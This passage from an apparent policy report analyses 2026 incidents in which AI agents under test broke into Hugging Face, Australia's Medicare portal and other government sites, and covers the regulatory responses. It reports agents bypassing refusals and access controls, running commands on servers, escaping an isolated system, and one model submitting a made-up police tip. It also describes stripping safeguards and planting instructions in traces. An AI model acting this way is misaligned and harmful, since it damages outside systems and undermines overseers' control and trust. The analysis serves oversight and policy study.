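Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers said they could not rule out that it gave them a misleading picture. They also acknowledged that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

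According to The Decoder, METR has argued that a thorough investigation also requires researchers to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar cases. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did during five days in July. But the public has only OpenAI's statements on why its staff missed the earlier warnings and whether its fixes will work, which are probably the questions that interest a regulator most.

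### Why Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model

Hugging Face wanted AI models to help analyse a record of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. It first tried leading commercial models over the internet. The analysis required sending them large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (Fortune, 2026). Because the company ran the model on its own machines, no provider could refuse its requests, and the logs, which contained stolen credentials, stayed on its systems. The analysis took hours, when it would normally have taken days. Hugging Face stressed that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models, and advised other companies to prepare for attacks by choosing and testing a model they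 could run themselves.

The outside researchers ran into the same problem. OpenAI's cyber filters interfered with their analysis until the company gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. They called this version crucial to their work. The researchers were in OpenAI's offices at the time, and a hospital's security team in the middle of an attack would find it harder to get an exception.

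These safeguards make it harder for unskilled criminals to use the best models. But Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told Axios that stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model is "trivial" (*OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026). Defenders can use open-weight models too, but they need suitable hardware and staff who can run the models. Hugging Face has both because AI models are its business.

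Using an unfamiliar model also carries risks. Running GLM 5.2 locally kept the logs private but would not have removed any weakness in the model itself. An attacker could plant instructions in the traces it leaves, hoping that a defender's model would read and obey them. CAISI had found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were much more likely to follow hidden instructions than agents built on American models, though that evaluation did not include models from Z.ai, the developer of GLM 5.2.

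A better answer is to approve defenders in advance. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives selected defenders fuller use of its models, but OpenAI added Hugging Face only after the attack. Trump's June order told CISA to help operators of critical infrastructure get AI tools for defence, and that help could include this kind of approval. Small organisations are unlikely to apply for a programme they may never need, so it would make sense to start with the security firms they call in an emergency.

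Delangue asked OpenAI to go further by giving independent researchers its complete records of the attack and committing $100 million worth of computing to help Hugging Face's users improve their defences, according to *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that it had met him but did not publicly accept either request at the time.

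### Other incidents and official inquiries

Other organisations were also affected. On 25 September OpenAI said it had notified dozens of third parties about potentially harmful or unexpected activity by its models during training and tests. The Commerce and Education Departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission were reportedly among those affected, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity*. OpenAI described Hugging Face as the most severe case it had found. An OpenAI agent also got into Australia's Medicare portal.

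Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed intrusions during tests of their own models. Anthropic had already reported a case in April involving an early version of Mythos, which was milder because a researcher had challenged the model to escape from an isolated system and send him a message. The model did so, but then took further steps, without being asked, to reach the wider internet.

On 23 July, within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to MeriTalk's *Hugging Face Hack Signals New Cyber Reality, FedRAMP Director Says*. Such a switch might have helped OpenAI shut down its models faster after the break-in. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on 20 July, took until 23 July to shut down the other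 work that used the same family of models, and found one more version still running on 29 July. The switch would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI did not know there was anything to switch off.

The Senate and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, have also opened inquiries. Senate committees can subpoena documents and witnesses, and the FTC can compel companies to hand over records, so they could examine the questions that OpenAI excluded from the researchers' remit, including why staff let the tests continue in June and July.

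### Whether existing cyber defences were enough

Some security specialists saw little need for a new kind of response to the incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argued that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its methods were not, so the remedies were familiar ones, such as isolating systems that run untrusted code and giving each account as little access as possible. David Weston, who leads security for AI agents at Microsoft, said in Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) that the response came down to basic security practices. CISA took a similar view of criminals' AI tools in a November alert covered by MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

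The outcome at Hugging Face partly supports them. The company detected the attack, shut the agents out within about two days and limited the damage without knowing what it was facing. But the attack also faded for reasons other than the company's defences. Many of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators the researchers identified, ended early on 12 July, before Hugging Face cut off access. The researchers do not know why. The agents had also found little that helped them with the test. A group that kept running, or that tried to destroy data, might have done far more harm.

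CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) treats the incident as a failure to control AI systems and argues that the world was lucky the harm was so limited. This is the more convincing reading, because ordinary cyber response worked at Hugging Face but failed at OpenAI, where the agents came from. Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA, told Axios that every organisation should be able to say whether it can spot an AI operating inside its network and shut it down fast. Hugging Face could do both. OpenAI had several chances to spot the problem, and its agents attacked OpenAI's own systems after Hugging Face had expelled them.

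CNAS recommends extending the June order's oversight to powerful models that companies use only internally. The order's access period is tied to a model's release, and OpenAI did not plan to release its research model. CNAS also repeats its call for more money for CAISI and recommends a legal duty to report serious incidents, including those involving internal models. Representative Moran had already introduced a bill on incident reporting in June. Federal agencies have so far relied on advice. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reported that in October CISA, the NSA and others published voluntary guidance on securing test environments.

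The scope and deadline of a reporting duty would affect how early officials hear about an incident. A law that covered only harm to outsiders would not have required OpenAI to report anything about the July attack until 20 July, when it learned what its agents had done. A law that also covered serious breaches of a developer's own controls could have applied on 5 July, when staff found that agents had taken over the package server. With a 24-hour deadline, officials would have heard about the takeover five days before the agents entered Hugging Face.

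## An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

About three weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The harm was small, but the government was slow to learn of the breach and depended on OpenAI to explain it.

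### What the agent was doing

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. The company teaches such models to find and interpret public information by giving them research questions on many subjects. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that one question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model was supposed to answer it from published statistics.

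The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency, and failed. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up aggregate figures on Medicare, the public health insurance system. The portal belongs to Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to make the server run commands sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. This happened between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June 2026 in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States), according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

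There appears to be no public list of the files the agent opened. OpenAI has said that the agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and retrieved aggregate statistics and credentials. The agent also wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* noted that the portal does not hold individuals' private data. The absence of private data is more reassuring than OpenAI's finding alone, because it doesn't depend on the company's review being complete.

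OpenAI told Services Australia in an email on 10 September that the review had found no evidence that the model accessed any credentials, but its public statement on 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A stolen credential can let an intruder come back or reach another system, so the agency needed to know early on whether the model had retrieved any.

OpenAI's review also found activity on three other government sites:

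- **Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.** Agents collected statistics that appear to have been public, and their attempts to get around access controls failed.
- **Victorian Department of Health.** Agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve settings and aggregate survey results from a reporting system. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this should have been accessible.
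- **New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research.** A model using a public crime-mapping tool received configuration data and operational logs, but no records of individuals.

Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had said a few days earlier that the activity on these three sites seemed "entirely normal" and involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. That assurance looks premature given OpenAI's later description of the Victorian case.

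The Medicare breach fits the definition of a control incident better than the events in AISI's July tests. OpenAI had intended the agent to use published statistics, and the portal had denied it access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

### From the breach to the prime minister's office

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) put the gap between the breach and OpenAI's email at 84 days, using the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email. The 84 days include both the delay in detecting the breach and the delay in reporting it. Australian agencies then took more time to pass the news on.

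| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discovers the breach | 18 June to 11 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 11 August to 10 September | 30 days |
| Services Australia reads the email | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 10 to 19 September | 9 days after the email |
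| Albanese tells the public | 24 September | 14 days after the email |

Detection took up almost two-thirds of the 84 days. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review what Information Age described as "billions" of training and evaluation runs. If Hugging Face had not noticed that attack, OpenAI might have started its review much later.

The notification delay is harder to excuse. OpenAI attributed it to "validating and investigating the facts", but Services Australia confirmed the flaw five days after the email arrived, with a weekend in between. OpenAI could have reported the flaw in August and sent the details later. Services Australia was working on repairs by 14 September, so the portal had probably been open to other intruders throughout the delay. OpenAI had been much quicker to tell Hugging Face.

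OpenAI also sent its email to a poor address, an inbox for public tip-offs about security flaws that staff checked only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. The company had better contacts, since Marles had met its chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived. It is not clear whether Altman knew of the breach when they met.

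Australia was responsible for the rest of the delay. The National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute also heard the news only after nine days. An ordinary report of a software flaw might not need to go to either of them, but this one explicitly described an OpenAI model running commands on a government server. In the tabled messages, officials also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

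#### Whether Australian systems noticed

Australian systems did not detect the breach, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why. Officials do not appear to have said publicly whether the portal's logs recorded the agent's commands. The logs may have held evidence from the start, because a server can record an intrusion that no person or program flags. If they did, Australia mainly needs better monitoring; otherwise, investigators have little evidence against which to check OpenAI's account.

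### Who responded, and under what law

Services Australia investigated first, with help from penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking a system with its owner's permission. The Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that also defends government networks, then supported a forensic investigation into matters including whether the agent had affected other government systems. The government set up a taskforce to rapidly review how agencies handle cyber incidents involving AI, whether OpenAI had broken the law, and whether the law was adequate.

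No law appears to have required OpenAI to tell Australia about the incident. Companies alone decided whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

Computer intrusion is a crime in Australia, and Marles said the breach "definitely" raised the question of whether someone had broken the law. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reports that government sources told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation their early view was that OpenAI probably had not broken the law. The Australian Federal Police later told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

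The police answer shows only that nobody had started the process that might have settled whether OpenAI acted lawfully, although Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* stated that the agent had broken no current law. A prosecutor would probably have struggled anyway, since criminal liability usually depends on what a person knew or intended, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant the agent to break in. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke later compared this gap to a person claiming not to have known that a gun was loaded.

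### The hearing of 6 October

OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Eight days later, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who had flown from the United States, apologised in person at a parliamentary inquiry into AI in Sydney. Altman had declined to attend.

Kwon told the inquiry that the response "was not good enough" and that the company had learned to tell people early, "even with partial information", The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported. OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately and update them regularly. It was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would monitor new models more closely during training. Immediate notification would shorten only the 30 days between discovery and the email. The review and extra monitoring deal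 with the 54 days before discovery, and outsiders cannot easily check either.

Kwon called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated", which was meant to reassure but reflects badly on the portal's security. If a model looking for spending figures could run commands on the server without a sophisticated attack, a criminal presumably could have too.

The government complained mostly about how OpenAI had reported the breach. Albanese told Altman that the company had taken "way too long" and that the form of the notification was unacceptable. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said that incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had fallen short. Marles stressed that the impact was "relatively minor".

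Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, and Anthropic took a similar position. Both companies have a commercial reason to cooperate because they want Australia's goodwill, and OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre near Sydney. A rule that applied to all companies would also keep those that report promptly from looking worse than those that stay silent.

### What the government decided

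On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review. He said they included mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. A new regulator would be able to evaluate models independently and impose penalties.

Some of this is less settled than the announcement suggested. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a Guardian report, says the review asked the government only to consider mandatory reporting and other duties for AI companies, including keeping safety controls in place throughout development, managing serious risks, publishing safety frameworks and allowing independent assessments. The government had not released the full review when Albanese spoke, and the deadline for reports was unclear.

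The review also proposed that officials consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. A developer could be liable if its model did something harmful and the developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended a break-in, but courts would have to decide which steps were reasonable for systems that even their developers struggle to predict. Companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties. That protection matters because fear of prosecution gives developers a reason not to search their old records too carefully, and Australia learned of the breach through OpenAI's search of its own records.

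Australia was moving towards regulation before the breach. Albanese had said in Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* that national AI laws would follow early in 2027. The breach gave the government a concrete example and made incident reporting a bigger part of the plan. In September Charlton expected to introduce a bill by the end of the year, but later reports put its introduction in 2027.

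Other recommendations would give government agencies clearer instructions on when to escalate a report. Burke said that the time between the detection of a software flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. At that speed, checking an inbox once a day is too slow. The review also recommends that agencies disconnect or isolate systems that don't need to be online. The Medicare portal was an old system, and Government Services Minister Katy Gallagher had already asked for its data to be moved to the government's newer, better-protected data site.

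### What Australia can test for itself

Australia's AI Safety Institute is young and has little public record of testing models. The government announced it in November 2025 to assess emerging AI capabilities (Australian Government, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, 2025). Its first publication was a report on the risks that arise when AI agents from different organisations interact, which the government commissioned from Gradient Institute, an outside research body (GovTech Review, *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents*, 2026). The GovTech Review article appeared on 12 August, and OpenAI's security team had written up the Medicare breach by that date. The national AI plan describes the government as still building expertise on advanced systems (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Keep Australians safe*).

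A larger institute would help with models that developers agree to share. It would probably not have prevented this breach, because OpenAI did not plan to release the model and had no duty to show it to anyone. A rule requiring companies to submit models before selling them in Australia would not have covered the model either.

Investigators in Canberra can examine the server and, if its logs are detailed enough, work out which commands it received and which files it sent out. To learn why the agent kept going after the portal refused it, or how often the same model had behaved this way elsewhere, they would need the agent's written reasoning, the records of other runs and preferably the model itself, all of which OpenAI holds. OpenAI offered Services Australia a briefing and "supporting evidence", but it would decide what to include. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack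 can't answer these questions, because the period they examined began a week after the Medicare breach.

OpenAI's consent might not be enough either, because the US government could ask developers to withhold new models from Australia, as it did with Britain's AISI. Australia could not rely on American test results instead while CAISI's reports remained unpublished.

Australia's best leverage is commercial. It can fine a company that has customers, staff or data centres in the country, and it can require incident reporting as a condition of doing business there. These measures could work on OpenAI, but they would do little against a developer with no Australian business whose agent reached an Australian server over the internet. Australia would then have to detect the intrusion itself, and it would need help from the developer's own government.

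## The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI apologised to Australia, President Trump and executives from six American companies signed a pledge on AI safety at the White House. Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (SIF), a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. The pledge has no legal force. The SIF has told AI companies they must report incidents immediately, but has not shown that it has the power to enforce this.

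### What the companies promised

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is at most two pages long. Its starting point is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes much of the text. Companies that train and deploy frontier models promise four layers of oversight:

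1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and they should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
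4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

OpenAI's experience in the summer suggests what the extra layers might add. Staff saw warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in but let the tests continue. A team whose only job was to check the controls might have asked why agents kept getting back onto the internet. If nobody had asked, an auditor could have told the board. But the attack took about three days, so an auditor who visits a few times a year would usually arrive too late to stop one like it.

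The companies decide most details of their own audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method. Each company picks its own auditor, whose reports go to the company's board committee. Listed companies also choose the firms that audit their accounts, but they must by law publish the audited figures, and regulators inspect the audit firms. The accord's published text does not require companies to publish audit results or regulators to inspect the auditors, so an auditor could find serious faults without any official learning of them.

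The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The text allows for stronger measures later, when "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### Who signed

Six executives signed alongside Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The White House's list from a December meeting names the same companies, except that it has SpaceX, another Musk company, in place of xAI.

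Other executives came to the White House that day but did not sign. They included Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Although Microsoft did not join the accord, it had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models. Amazon and Microsoft run many of the data centres that other developers depend on.

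Zuckerberg seems to have played the largest part in originating the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said he began thinking about it the week before, at a White House state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that he pitched the idea there and then wrote the draft.

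### The deadlines, and what happens if a company misses them

The accord came without dates. Administration officials met the six companies on 3 December and announced some, which CNA reported.

| Deadline | What the companies should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for introducing internal controls |
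| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies "agreed" to hire auditors and "committed" to the minimum standards, but said only that they "will aim" to have their board committees meet in time. The White House does not appear to have set a date for the first completed audit. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who had not yet examined anything.

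A company that fails to comply faces no penalty under the accord. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the lunch before the signing, said the accord was voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and, when asked why the rules weren't tougher, said the chief executives "love" America, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. He also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he named no members and did not explain how it would work.

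Existing law might still apply to some broken promises. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat the claim as deceptive. Investors could sue over a similar claim in a share offering. Both cases would depend on a false statement, so a company that openly announced it was abandoning the audits would probably face neither.

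### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the SIF on social media on 4 October. He gave it the job of ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and made it the government's point of contact with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force (SIF). He previously led the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, who heads technology at the Defense Department; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and that former Secretary of State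 Condoleezza Rice takes part from outside government. The SIF reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The SIF is a little like the working group that Egan and colleagues had proposed eleven months earlier, but different people run it. Clayton can bring what the intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers, and as a former financial regulator he has dealt with companies reluctant to disclose bad news. Neither background gives him engineers who can examine a model, so the SIF will still need the Commerce Department's testing centre or a similar body.

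The SIF formally adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, and divided up the work.

| Area | Leader | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and response | Emil Michael | Design a way for developers to warn the government of incidents |
| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor | Lead the committee on essential services |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson | Coordinate the Justice Department, the FTC and other agencies |
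| Accord | Jay Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross | Oversee how companies carry out their promises |
| Risk study | David Sacks | Assess the main dangers |

CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, which covers a television interview with Clayton, is the source for most of these assignments. Kupor's assignment is surprising because his office deals with federal employment, and CISA already advises the owners of power grids and hospitals.

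The SIF also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability". The last would cover agents that act without instruction. This appears to be the study that Sacks will lead. He reportedly intervened in May to delay an earlier version of Trump's executive order on frontier models, so critics may doubt that he will recommend strict rules.

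Hindustan Times lists a broader set of subjects for the SIF's own report to Trump, including civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation. AFP's story ran in Deccan Chronicle under the headline *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The charter reportedly also calls for the SIF to examine whether AI developers should have a legal duty to notify the government of security breaches, hacks and attempts to get round their safeguards.

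The SIF has 120 days to do its work and, according to the White House's account of the 15 October meeting, will exist only for that long. If counted from the meeting, the 120 days end on 12 February 2027, 12 days after the accord's last announced deadline. Unless Trump extends the SIF, it will disband then, too soon to see whether the companies' auditors find anything. The White House does not appear to have said who would take over.

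### The Justice Department's task force

Attorney General Todd Blanche created a separate Super Intelligence Task Force at the Justice Department in a memorandum of 13 October, which the department made public on 5 November. It is mainly concerned with misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that commit fraud and other offences. The National Law Review (2026) sets out the six jobs that Blanche gave it:

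- Organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.
- Prevent clashes between investigations by different divisions and US attorneys' offices.
- Recommend enforcement priorities.
- Act as the department's main contact with the SIF.
- Absorb an earlier AI task force and coordinate civil lawsuits that the department brings.
- Write guidance on prosecuting AI-related offences and judging companies' compliance measures, and advise on legislation that supports innovation "without burdensome regulation".

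Blanche designated Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss as co-chairs. The FBI and the department's criminal, civil, antitrust, fraud and national security divisions each send a representative, according to ExecutiveGov.

If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they open an AI-related investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. The National Law Review warns that this tends to slow investigations and gives companies' lawyers another place to argue their case. Blanche's memorandum says that the process should not cause delay and that prosecutors can skip it in an emergency, such as an imminent threat to public safety or a risk of losing evidence.

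The guidance on compliance could give the accord some indirect legal weight. Federal prosecutors already consider a company's internal controls when they decide whether to charge it. A signatory that promised an audit but never arranged it might then look worse to prosecutors than one that tried. Weiss has said the department plans to press companies to maintain safeguards over how their systems behave and to strengthen routine reporting of risks.

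As in Australia, an agent that breaks into a network on its own fits less easily into this work, because there may be nobody who knew about the break-in or intended it.

### Visa forms and a false murder tip

The SIF's first case arrived a week before its first meeting. Anthropic had been searching the records of its models' tests since July, first cybersecurity tests and then any test in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. On 9 October it published new cases. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that they included models running commands through basic software flaws, submitting forms they should not have, and getting round restrictions on public data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic did not name the organisations and said some of them had asked it not to.

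#### The State Department

The State Department identified itself as the agency involved. An Anthropic test model had submitted 20 applications for nonimmigrant visas through a public form on the department's website. The department did not process them because they were all incomplete. It said nobody had compromised its systems.

Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the live website and submitted it. Anthropic described a similar case without naming the agency, so the link to the visa forms is likely but not certain.

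Reports also disagree about when most of the applications were filed. One dates from May 2026. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts the other 19 in August 2025, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts them in August 2026. Anthropic took more than a year to find those 19 if PJ Media is right, and less than two months if HuffPost Greece is.

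#### The Philadelphia police

The other episode took place during a test on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 came across a website where the Philadelphia police were asking for information about an unsolved murder. It wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and submitted the form, leaving the name and contact fields blank. No such sighting had taken place. The website's spam filter caught the tip before homicide detectives saw it.

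Anthropic concluded that Claude had only been producing example content for its task and had not been trying to mislead anyone. That may be right, but a detective who received the tip could not have known that. If the filter had let the tip through, police might have spent time looking for a person who did not exist, or questioned someone who happened to fit the description.

| | State Department | Philadelphia police |
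|---|---|---|
| Event | May 2026 (one form); August 2025 or August 2026 (19 forms) | 18 July 2026 |
| Anthropic detects it | Late September 2026 | 28 September 2026 |
| Anthropic notifies the agency | 8 October 2026 | 7 October 2026 |
| Detection delay | Around four months for the May form | 72 days |
| Notification delay | Roughly one to two weeks | 9 days |

The Philadelphia case took 81 days from event to notification, almost as long as the 84 days in OpenAI's Medicare breach. Anthropic took longer than OpenAI to notice the event, but reported it nine days after discovery, compared with OpenAI's 30. Philadelphia police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. A rule requiring Anthropic to report on the day of discovery would have shortened the delay by only nine days. To avoid the other 72 days, Anthropic would have had to monitor its tests as they ran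 or search the records sooner.

Anthropic said the newly disclosed cases had "minimal real-world impact". It had already cut off live internet access in some of its riskier tests, and has now done so in all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This protects outsiders, but the company will learn less about how its models behave on the real websites that customers will ask them to use.

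### The demand for immediate disclosure

The SIF responded on 9 October, the day Anthropic contacted it. In a statement quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), its leaders said that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repeat. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they added. They also warned that they would not accept late reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility".

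The leaders described Anthropic's cases as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". "Unauthorized" is a fair description, but "fraudulent" is harder to justify because fraud usually requires intent to deceive, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic knew about the forms when the model sent them.

#### What makes it compulsory

The SIF called disclosure a national security obligation, but its statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement (Aydogan 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). It does not appear to have cited a law either. A White House task force cannot create a legal duty for private companies by announcing one. President Biden's 2023 reporting requirement rested on the Defense Production Act, and even that was open to challenge. Under its charter, the SIF is reportedly meant to consider whether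 notification should become a legal requirement, which suggests that officials knew it was not one.

Clayton said a week later that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing by AI companies. Those agencies enforce existing laws. They could act against a company that lied about an incident, or perhaps one that left customers exposed to a danger it knew about. Neither has an obvious basis for penalising a developer merely for telling the State Department two weeks late about some incomplete forms.

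Companies that want the administration's goodwill may still comply with the demand. The Commerce Department's June order against two Anthropic models showed what officials can do to a developer they distrust. But a company under such pressure has to guess what will satisfy officials, who can treat one company more harshly than another.

The SIF did not say whether "immediately" means hours or days, or how serious an event must be to trigger the duty. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic's nine days in the Philadelphia case was acceptable. If the duty starts when a company discovers an incident, a company could avoid being late by never searching its records.

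#### Emil Michael's reporting system

Michael's committee is meant to fill these gaps. The White House wants it to work out how developers should warn the government, early and in a standard way, about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and "other issues".

Requiring developers to report every jailbreak could make the system unmanageable. Users constantly find new ways around models' safeguards, and most reveal nothing dangerous, so officials would struggle to pick out the few that matter. A threshold would help, such as covering only jailbreaks that give a user serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Unintended actions by agents need a different test, because the false murder tip involved no jailbreak or hack and would count only as one of the "other issues".

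It also matters who receives the reports. Michael works for the Defense Department, which buys AI models and has labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. A developer might hesitate to send details of its failures to a customer it is in a legal dispute with. A civilian office that awards no contracts would be a better first recipient, and it could pass on whatever the military needed to know.

Hoefer adds that the most useful report is also the most dangerous for the company that writes it. It might explain what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Officials need those details to prevent a repeat, but a prosecutor or someone suing the company could use them as evidence. The SIF has one committee to collect reports and another to coordinate law enforcement. Its vice chair, Ferguson, leads the law enforcement committee and also chairs the FTC, which has already opened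 an inquiry into AI developers. Without a rule on how the committees share reports, lawyers will probably advise companies to write as little as possible.

The day after the SIF's first meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance on handling incidents in which agents exceed their instructions. Its practices are voluntary, so within a week one part of the government had told companies that reporting was "not optional" and another had told them it was voluntary.

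### The argument over who should lead

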